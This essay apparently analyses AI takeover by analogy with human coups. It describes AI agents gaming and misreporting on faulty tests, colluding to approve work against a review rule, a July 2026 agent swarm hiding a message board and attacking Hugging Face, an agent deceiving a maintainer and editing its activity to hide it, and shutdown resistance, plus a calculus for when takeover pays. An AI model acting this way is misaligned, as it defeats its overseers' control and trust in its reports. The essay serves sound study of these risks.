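People have occasionally ruled for a long time without a recognised claim. In the seventh and eighth centuries, officials called mayors of the palace increasingly governed the Frankish kingdoms on behalf of the Merovingian kings. One of them, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne in the 650s and was killed for it. His successors mostly left the title with the old dynasty until 751, when Pepin took the crown with the pope's approval. The mayors were also great landowners with armed followers, so they had much more than access. Still, they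 could govern without the crown as long as the king was harmless. An AI with enough access might similarly leave every human official in place.

### What governments have delegated

The United States is a good place to check how much access and authority AI already has, because its government is adopting AI quickly and publishes much of its policy.

AI now does a lot of routine work in government. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. Outside the military, Cressman (2026) writes in the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* that AI is quickly becoming embedded in public systems for health, housing, employment and benefits. The playbook advises state and local agencies to assign a human overseer and keep an audit trail for each AI agent, meaning a system that carries out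 tasks on its own.

Some newer military uses of AI come closer to command. One tool built from AI agents is meant to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

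The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star headquarters that should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials intend to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January. The command will be an ordinary military hierarchy, with people in charge of the robots.

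Formally, people have kept nearly all of the authority. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum also requires that the systems these agencies field be steerable and controllable, with clear accountability under the chain of command. Existing Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define the phrase.

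A Senate committee tried to make this more precise in a draft defence bill the same month. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require human operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene, and switch to manual control. The weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The draft bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work as expected, but the proposed Pentagon budget would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

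These rules do more to protect human authority than to limit AI systems' access. A commander who approves one of four suggested targets has made a lawful human decision, but the software determined which four the commander saw. The classification pilot may deserve more attention than the drones, because coup-makers in Singh's account win by controlling what other officers know, and a system that sorts a government's secrets could affect what many officials know. It is only a pilot, though, and nothing suggests that the system makes the final decisions.

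In some ways an AI's place in government is much less secure than an officer's, because a government can't replace its whole officer corps by changing suppliers, as it can with AI models. The June memorandum calls for models from several vendors, so no single model should end up running everything. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the administration's policy.

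If we had to place today's AI systems in Albrecht and colleagues' scheme, they would probably rank below the combat officers. They resemble a very large clerical staff that sees a lot of information but can't command troops. This supports the objection from social position for current AI. It is less reassuring about future AI, because clerks become harder to do without as they take on more of the work each year.

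### Hanson's servants and Kokotajlo's island

In a discussion of Robin Hanson's essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected that AIs would gradually accumulate influence until some coalition of them controlled the future. Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared humans facing AIs to animals facing humans, who coordinate far better than animals do. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

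Hanson thinks AIs will be inside human society from the start, as the servants of many different people, and that this position will protect against a takeover. The objection from social position is that an AI would struggle to take over because it has no place in society. The two arguments can both be right at different times, but a critic who uses both should say which one applies to which AI.

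Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if they use it to solve alignment or to limit what AIs can do. He didn't think that starting out as servants would make much difference by itself. To show why, he invented an island:

1. Atlantis is an agrarian empire in the middle of the Atlantic. It has the technology of ancient Greece and large deposits of coal, oil, gold and rare earths.
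2. European explorers find it in 1500. Cliffs surround the whole island, so no army can land without the Atlanteans' permission.
3. For religious reasons, the Atlanteans forbid themselves to learn any foreign language or to understand European ideas. They may fire a European gun, but they may not know how it works or how to make one.
4. The Europeans are too weak to conquer the island, so they trade with it. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs, in ever larger numbers.
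5. By 1800 there are a hundred Europeans for every Atlantean. Europeans do the menial work, the management and the research. Both groups have modern weapons, but the Europeans are much better at using them.

As Kokotajlo understands Hanson's reasoning, the Atlanteans should still be in charge, because the change was gradual and the Europeans arrived as servants on terms the Atlanteans chose. Kokotajlo finds this extremely implausible and thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their rights or their lives long before 1800.

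Most readers will probably agree with him about Atlantis, but whether they should also agree about AI depends on which of the island's unusual features produce that result.

The minerals only give the Europeans a reason to come. The cliffs rule out an invasion, so the Atlanteans can lose control only to people they let in. This makes the test fairer to Hanson, since an invasion would show nothing about servants. The hundred-to-one ratio makes the story more striking, but the Europeans would be in a strong position even with equal numbers, as long as only they could run the economy and maintain the weapons.

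The ban on learning matters much more. Kokotajlo included it to represent his assumption that humans won't be able to keep up with AI however hard they try. He notes that in real colonial history, the weaker side could in principle learn what the stronger side knew. Japan did so in the late nineteenth century. It hired thousands of foreign experts to build railways, teach in universities and train its army, and paid some of them as much as government ministers. It also sent students abroad. The foreign experts never came close to taking over, and Japan replaced them once Japanese people could do the work.

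The kings of Hawaii appointed foreign-born ministers from the 1840s, and planters brought in labourers from overseas. By 1890 Native Hawaiians made up less than half of the population. In 1887 a militia of mostly white residents forced the king to sign away most of his powers, and in 1893 a group drawn largely from the same community overthrew his successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani. Lorrin Thurston, a leading plotter, had been the kingdom's interior minister, and Sanford Dole, who headed the new government, had been a judge on its supreme court.

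Hawaii is an imperfect test because American troops came ashore from a warship during the overthrow, which the cliffs of Atlantis would have prevented, and disease had killed most of the native population over the previous century. But it is evidence against the idea that a gradual transition on the hosts' own terms keeps them safe. It also gives some support to the objection from social position, because Thurston and Dole were insiders who had held high office. An AI might do an interior minister's work for years without anyone recognising it as one.

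The ban on languages has a weaker counterpart for AI. Atlanteans can't eavesdrop on their servants, but AI systems mostly work in human languages, so their developers can read what they write. This gives humans an advantage, though it shrinks as the work gets harder to follow. People might then need one AI to explain what another is doing, much as an Atlantean might have to hire one European to watch the rest.

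Kokotajlo also assumes, without listing it, that the Europeans arrive with purposes of their own, such as providing for their families and probably governing themselves. Readers take this for granted because the Europeans are human. But an AI's aims come from its training, and if training gave it the aims its makers intended, it might run the whole economy and still hand over control when asked. The thought experiment therefore shows what could happen if AIs are misaligned, but gives no reason to expect that they will be.

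Hanson's doubt about a coalition is also better founded than Kokotajlo allows. Each European works for a particular Atlantean, even though the Atlanteans' laws divide the island into two peoples and so make it easy to picture the Europeans acting together. Europeans also spent much of the period from 1500 to 1800 at war with one another, so the retainers of one Atlantean lord might well fight for him against the retainers of another. Kokotajlo answers that Europeans managed to divide up other people's continents while fighting among themselves.

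But the Atlanteans could lose even if the Europeans never united. A lord whose estates, workshops and guns all depended on his Europeans would have to keep them from leaving for a rival, so he might offer them land, then offices, then a vote. Each concession would make sense to the lord. After enough concessions, the Atlanteans would no longer govern Atlantis, and this could happen without a coup.

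## Would the checks that contain human coups also contain AIs?

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Robin Hanson asks why firms and armies, which mostly cope with disobedient managers and generals, would not also cope with disobedient AIs. Most people who compare AI takeover to a coup want to show that AI is dangerous, but Hanson uses the comparison to question that.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did. Many suppliers would sell gradually improving systems of similar ability, and people would deal with most problems as they appeared. AIs would replace humans in familiar roles, such as employee, landlord or soldier, so they would mostly hurt people in the ways that humans in those roles already do. Competition limits that harm, because workers can leave a bad employer and every army has to take other armies into account. An AI might be cleverer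 than any human, but it would face rival AIs, and humans would have AI advisers.

Hanson imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars to the right places. The firm would notice quickly and replace the AI. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do real damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but so could a human manager or general. If someone else loses a firm or an army, Hanson doesn't see why he should worry much more about losing it to an AI than to a group of people. He would rely on liability insurance for AIs that drive cars or fly planes, since these could hurt bystanders.

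The record of human coups is less reassuring than this suggests. About half of the attempts in Singh's data succeeded, so the safeguards must work mostly by discouraging people from trying. They would discourage an AI less if, as Shulman suggests, it cared little about losing individual copies. Insurance can cover a crashed taxi but not the overthrow of the government, because it pays out only while there are courts to enforce the policy. Replacement also works less well if most suppliers sell versions of the same few models, because a taxi firm that replaced its AI might get another version of the same model.

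Hanson says he would change his mind if AI progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that it came in very large jumps, because one team's AI might then suddenly overpower all the others and competition could not restrain it. Yudkowsky expects something like this. Hanson thinks it unlikely, because jumps in narrow technologies tend to average out across a field as broad as mental work. In 2022 he saw the leading systems as close in ability, improving gradually, and not "remotely inclined to mount a coup".

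Kokotajlo objected that many people who expect smooth progress, including Paul Christiano, still worry about AI coups. Smooth progress would produce many AIs of similar strength, which protects humans only if the AIs restrain each other. If they act together, humans face all of them at once. AIs could do this without merging into a single system, just as officers act together in a coup. Hanson finds it quite implausible that AIs would naturally merge, which he takes Yudkowsky to claim, but that doesn't rule out their acting together.

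### A billion copies

Another sceptical argument starts, like Singh's theory, from the need for plotters to coordinate. People who talk about "the AI" staging a coup treat what may be a billion running copies as one agent. They overlook the work of organising a plot, hiding it and keeping control afterwards, at which many human plotters fail.

Someone who accepts this argument can still expect AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and power. AIs might acquire rights, earn money and gradually come to run institutions, all within the law. Humans might keep a place in that world because its laws and customs would have developed from human ones. By Shulman's definition, such a transfer would be a takeover only if it happened against humanity's will.

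The usual reply is that AIs would coordinate much more easily than people do. Copies of a model share its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves), so they probably share most of its values. This could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If 300 plotters, like the human proxies considered earlier, each have an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret only about 5% of the time. If the plotters are copies that would all make the same choice, it stays secret 99% of the time.

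Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they see different things and their output is partly random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that the agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and escalated to self-replicating malware. They came into conflict despite having identical weights because each was trying to follow its own instructions. Copies would be more dependable conspirators if training had given them all a goal that outweighed their instructions, which is what people who worry about misaligned AI fear.

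Copying also helps overseers. A developer can offer thousands of copies of an AI a fake invitation to join a plot and see how they respond, whereas a government can't copy a general to test his loyalty.

AIs might also be able to check each other's intentions by reading each other's code, whereas a human plotter has to guess whether a colonel is sincere. This advantage is still mostly hypothetical, because an AI working for a customer usually can't inspect its own weights, let alone a rival's, and researchers who can inspect weights understand only part of what they find.

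### Rivals who combine

Even AIs with different goals might combine against humans. Kokotajlo thinks this is the natural coalition. He argues that several AIs could well join the humans first to defeat another AI, but that some other party would then become the next target. As AIs grow stronger, humans would contribute less to each new alliance, and an AI that still needed human support may get it more easily by lying than by making promises it means to keep. Humans would eventually be the weakest party, and the AIs would have little reason to include them. Kokotajlo thinks AIs that were only as good at coordinating as humans would probably still stage a coup once it was likely to succeed.

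The colonial rivals he cites sometimes even fought side by side. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to suppress the Boxer uprising in China, and two of them, Russia and Japan, went to war with each other four years later.

Rivalry between stronger powers has also sometimes protected the weaker side. Ethiopia bought weapons from competing European states and used them to defeat Italy in 1896. The Iroquois played France and Britain off against each other for decades, although they lost most of their leverage when France gave up Canada in 1763. So humans might do quite well as long as the AIs remained divided and roughly equal. The Iroquois case fits Kokotajlo's expectation that such protection doesn't last.

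Sceptics can answer that laws and norms would make violence unattractive to AIs, as they do to officers. But norms restrain only agents that accept them, and laws restrain the rest only through fear of punishment. Current language models have strong habits of following norms. However, an AI that obeyed the law even when breaking it would serve its goals better would already be largely aligned, and sceptics can't just assume that AIs will be. An ambitious general may obey only because he would lose if he rebelled. The prospect of losing could restrain AIs too, provided that whoever enforces the law stays stronger than they are and is not another AI that might join them.

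### How cheating spreads

Researchers can now test how AI agents influence each other's conduct. The largest such study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent submitted correct code anyway or reported the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, usually with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected".

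| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work in the record | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |
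| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first team experiment, 33% of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it is too early to conclude much about which company's agents are more honest.

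Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. King Juan Carlos had a similar advantage in 1981 because he went on television before the plotters' victory looked official.

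These agents copied each other's misconduct, but they were not conspiring. They had no joint aim, and none of them needed the others to cheat in order to pass, whereas a coup is a coordination game in which an officer who acts alone is ruined. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gave agents permission, or showed them a method that worked. Recruitment made almost no difference. When the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The habit was also limited, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results can't show whether agents would copy something as serious as sabotage.

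### Cartels and colluding inspectors

Experiments on collusion come closer to conspiracy, because each agent's success depends on what the others do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the sceptics. It had AI sellers set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, without telling them to collude. Two agents instructed to pursue long-term profit kept prices about 22% above the competitive level, apparently to avoid a price war. The markup fell to 10% when one of the two pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one could see less data than the other.

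Collusion also weakened as the number of sellers grew. Three sellers managed a markup of 36%, but four managed 11% and five only 3%. If five sellers can't sustain a cartel, a secret alliance of thousands looks difficult. But a difference in size between two models did not break the cartel, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. That is a little worrying for anyone who hopes that weaker AIs will keep stronger ones in check.

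A cartel is a hard case for collusion, since each member can profit by undercutting the rest. Where nobody gains by defecting, collusion lasts longer. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when someone discovers it and tries Hanson's remedies. Two agents checked each other's work under a rule that they could approve it only after reading the complete log. The log never fit through the channel between them, so the rule required them to reject everything, but approving usually earned more reward. Once a pair had settled into approving each other's work anyway, Cahyono changed one thing at a time:

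- **Stopping the reward.** The agents were from three models, by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. Pairs who knew that the reward had ended still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds respectively.
- **Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped.** The newcomer never broke the rule, so the collusion ended, but the remaining agent went on approving work improperly.
- **Replacing one agent while the reward continued.** Collusion often returned. Even when the newcomer was a different company's model, it returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.
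- **Wiping both agents' memory after the reward had stopped.** Collusion ended every time.
- **Enlarging the channel so that the log fit.** The agents almost always rejected faulty work, as the rule intended.

So firing the offender works if the job no longer rewards the offence. Hanson's taxi firm would have to ask why its scheduler misbehaved before it installed another. The firm could also erase the memory of every AI involved, which no government can do to its officers. However, the agents' offence was very mild. They waived a rule they had no way to satisfy, as many human inspectors would.

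Human plotters are in most danger when they approach the first few colleagues, any of whom might report them. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) studied this step with AI agents and found that they could recognise willing partners from hints in ordinary public discussion, sometimes without being told to signal. Monitors often missed the exchange even when they could read the whole conversation. In *Colosseum* (2026), giving two agents a secret channel changed their behaviour on measures of collusion, although nobody had asked them to collude.

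### The swarm of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents came much closer to a conspiracy, during a test that wasn't designed to study collusion. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test to work on separately. About 1,200 of them found each other through a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy with leaders who assigned jobs. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and worked to hide what they had done. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did.

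Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the incident in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI systems may be both better at coordinating than humans and much faster. Kokotajlo had predicted roughly this, and Hanson had doubted it. Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions describes a dispute over the incident between people who see an early machine civilisation and security sceptics who see badly isolated software, exposed passwords and a careless test.

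The sceptics are right that the usual checks were weak. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI also believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating AI made them more likely to defer to other agents, which developers could presumably change. The attack also had a smaller aim than a human conspiracy of this size normally would. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, describes it as an offshoot of an effort to cheat on the test.

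The agents' silence is harder to explain. By the earlier calculation, if 1,200 people each had even a 1% independent chance of reporting the scheme, it would almost certainly have been exposed. Anderson's partial explanation is that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The swarm's members were therefore self-selected, much like those of a plot that starts among discontented officers. OpenAI once cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

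Anderson is also concerned about failures that involve no plotting. Many copies of a model may work in the same codebase or read the same website, and something they all encounter there could make them misbehave at about the same time. Governments often catch human plotters while they are still recruiting, but here there would be no recruitment to catch. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Rulers have long tried something similar by keeping a presidential guard separate from the regular army, though in Niger in 2023 the commander of that guard led the coup.

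## Does the analogy assume that AIs want power as humans do?

General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the guard commander who overthrew Niger's president in 2023, was reportedly about to lose his post. That is a familiar human motive, but an AI has no career to protect. Critics of the analogy therefore object that we can't learn anything about machines from human coups and conquests.

The people in these histories are also unusually ambitious humans. Natural selection favoured a desire for status because it brought our ancestors food, allies and mates within their groups, but few people try to seize a state. Many millions have served in armed forces since 1950, and the coup datasets contain fewer than 500 attempts. Cortés and Lenin may therefore be poor guides to how an AI would behave.

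### Pinker and LeCun

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for more than a decade that intelligence does not imply a desire for power. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and held that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. He wrote that stories about clever robots deposing their makers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots exist because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate in a particular way. He found it telling that technologists seldom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone.

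In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Dominance therefore seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. Zador and LeCun also argued that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. According to Business Insider, LeCun later told the Financial Times that intelligence and the desire to dominate don't go together even in humans, and gave Einstein as an example.

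In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still called most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", beginning with one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. His long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

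That passage is an odd target for a critic of alpha-male psychology, because the AI in it shows none. It builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, then kills them when it finds them "too much of an impediment". The story may be far-fetched, but the AI in it wants room to build more than it wants to rule people.

Pinker is right that being smart is different from wanting something, and the people he criticises agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Pinker and LeCun infer that engineers can give AI harmless goals, while Bostrom infers that nobody can count on an intelligent machine to have good ones. Which inference matters more depends on how reliably engineers can instil the goals they intend. Zador and LeCun assume engineers can do this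 reliably when they write that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Pinker's confidence in engineers also rested on his forecast in 2015 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been, which he expected to leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, describes occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much better, shortly before it did. The promise that engineers will have time to fix whatever goes wrong depends on slow progress, though the argument about motives doesn't.

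### Power as a means

The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI to enjoy power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a machine built only to play chess would, without careful design, resist being switched off, copy itself and acquire resources. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do this, because it can't win games while switched off and can win more of them with more computers.

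Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five things that would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals:

- staying in existence
- keeping its present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, puts the argument more briefly by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied in a public exchange in 2019 that the robot would have no more interest in staying on once it had delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His reply works well for a short task like fetching coffee, but people also want AI to run companies and research programmes, and switching off an AI at any time during a year-long task would get in the way of finishing it.

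Humans also seek power as a means to other ends. Lenin wanted the Russian state in order to build socialism, and a general who never wanted to be president may seize power because he fears arrest. The historical cases therefore depend less on a love of domination than Pinker's account suggests, though they still involve people who badly wanted something they could not get by waiting.

### How much instrumental convergence proves

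Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A toy example conveys the idea. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among *n* other outcomes. Suppose also that its goal gives every outcome a random value from the same distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the AI does better by staying on is

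*n* / (*n* + 1).

With two outcomes to choose from, that is 67%, and with 99 it is 99%. Most possible goals favour keeping options open.

But developers don't pick goals at random. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. The theorem doesn't establish whether training is accurate enough to avoid the dangerous goals, however many there are.

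David Thorstad, also a philosopher, criticises these results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He separates claims that are often confused. It is fairly uncontroversial that more power would help with many goals, much as a larger budget would help most government departments. It is a much stronger claim that an AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have not established it. In the toy example, the AI only avoids being switched off, and the calculation does not imply that it would overthrow anyone.

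J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more mixed conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory, he found that even agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires, leave less to chance and prefer having more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Arepo (2026), a self-described non-expert, is harsher in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that nobody has defined the concept clearly enough to yield real predictions, and that on the most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour badly.

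Another objection is that the instrumental convergence thesis would also predict that many people attempt coups. Hardly any two people share all their values, and power would help almost everyone get what they want, yet very few people try to overthrow a government. A good explanation is that most of them would fail, and that they have a tolerable life to lose. But this means that a forecast can't rest on instrumental convergence alone, and must also consider the odds of success and the value of the alternatives.

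### Carlsmith's framework

Carlsmith, whose estimate of takeover risk Kokotajlo thought too low, has set out what would have to be true before a takeover attempt made sense to an AI. His conditions fall into three groups:

1. The AI must be able to make complicated plans, carry them out consistently, and include takeover among the plans it considers.
2. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use. If it wants coffee within five minutes, a takeover that lasts a month is no help.
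3. Its incentives must favour the attempt. They depend on how much it would value the world after a successful takeover, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how good its best peaceful alternative is, and how strongly it objects to the necessary steps, such as lying or killing.

Developers will probably create much of the first two groups deliberately, because an AI that can run a company for a year needs to make long-range plans and care how they turn out. But Carlsmith thinks the time horizon is a weak point in the usual arguments. Writers often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the universe, and a year-long job gives it no obvious reason to.

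He also thinks that the classic arguments for AI risk, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, rely heavily on assuming that takeover would be very easy for the AI. If an AI could almost certainly succeed, and by many routes, the details of its motives would hardly matter. Bostrom imagines an AI with the modest goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. An AI that refused to lie could pick a route that required no lies. But if takeover is difficult, a modest goal may not be worth the risk, and even fairly crude training against deception might block the only routes available.

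An AI might start toward takeover without planning it, wanting only a little more freedom or a few more resources at first and then seeking more. Carlsmith expects that such an AI would aim directly at takeover at some stage, and notes that human rebellions are often more all-or-nothing.

### A worked inequality

Much of the framework fits into one line. Let *S* be the value that an AI puts on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, *B* the value of its best cooperative option, and *p* its estimate of the probability of success. The attempt is attractive when

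*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

If success is better than failure, this is the same as

*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

With *S* = 100, *F* = 0 and *B* = 60, *p* must exceed 0.6. The soldiers in the earlier example were deciding whether to join somebody else's coup, whereas this threshold applies to whoever would start one. It moves a long way when the values change:

| Change from the original example | *p* must exceed |
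|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 |
| Failure is a disaster for the AI (*F* = −100) | 0.80 |
| Failure costs the AI little (*F* = 50) | 0.20 |
| Cooperation gives it nearly everything it wants (*B* = 95) | 0.95 |
| Cooperation gives it almost nothing (*B* = 5) | 0.05 |
| Its goal could use far more resources (*S* = 1,000) | 0.06 |
| It dislikes the means, at a cost of 30 whether it wins or loses | 0.90 |

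A human's *S* usually has a ceiling, since even a dictator can live in only so many palaces. An AI's *S* depends entirely on its goal. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use any amount of hardware, while one whose goal is to pass a test gains nothing more from the world's computers once it has passed.

An AI's *F* could be better or worse than a human's. For a general, *F* may mean prison or death. Losing one copy might mean very little to an AI, as Shulman suggests, which would make it bolder. But its developer might respond to a failed attempt by retraining every copy. That would leave nothing with the AI's goal, whereas a dead general's comrades may carry on his cause.

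An officer's *B* is a salary, a chance of promotion and a pension. An AI's *B* is high if training gave it roughly the goals its developers intended, since cooperating then achieves most of what it wants. An AI with very different goals, whose developers are about to correct them, is closer to Tchiani's reported situation. Developers could raise its *B*, for example by promising to store the uncorrected version and use it again, though the AI would have to believe them.

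Of the four terms, only *p* doesn't depend on what the AI wants. As *p* approaches 1, the condition reduces to *S* > *B*, so almost any unsatisfied goal is enough to motivate an attempt. This explains why people who expect superintelligence to win easily worry so little about its exact motives. As *p* approaches 0, only an agent that would rather fail than carry on as it is would make the attempt. The inequality assumes that the AI weighs expected values, which systems that act partly from habit may not do.

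### What training seems to instil

LeCun is right that no AI has evolved by natural selection, but training is also a form of selection. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a grader (usually automated) scores them, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. The model might learn to want what its developers wanted, or just a high score. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader normally rewards what the developers want.

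Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They copied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents describing the reverse. Each model then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task.

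| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. In another example, the model ignored a user's request for an odd number when a note in the file showed that the grader rewarded even ones.

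This is a wish for approval, or something that works like one, so these models resemble courtiers more than usurpers. But Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being modified or to gain influence later. Even a model that sincerely wants approval is dependable only while the grader can see what it does. It might also seek power in order to control the grading, a motive no human usurper has had.

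AI companies are greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models more likely to discover and rely on the strategy of tracking what the grader rewards, because it scores well in many different training environments. This forecast is about seeking approval and isn't evidence that any AI wants power. But by the same logic, power-seeking should spread if gaining power raises scores on many different training tasks.

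### The incident of July 2026

A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced behaviour that looks much more like a plot. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and disabling their developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

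In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

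AISI concluded that the agent was trying to finish the exercise, whereas a person who did all this would probably want money, revenge or influence. No one had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could not succeed in the intended way, but agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed. None of them tried to break out of AISI's isolated test environment, as an agent that wanted freedom might have.

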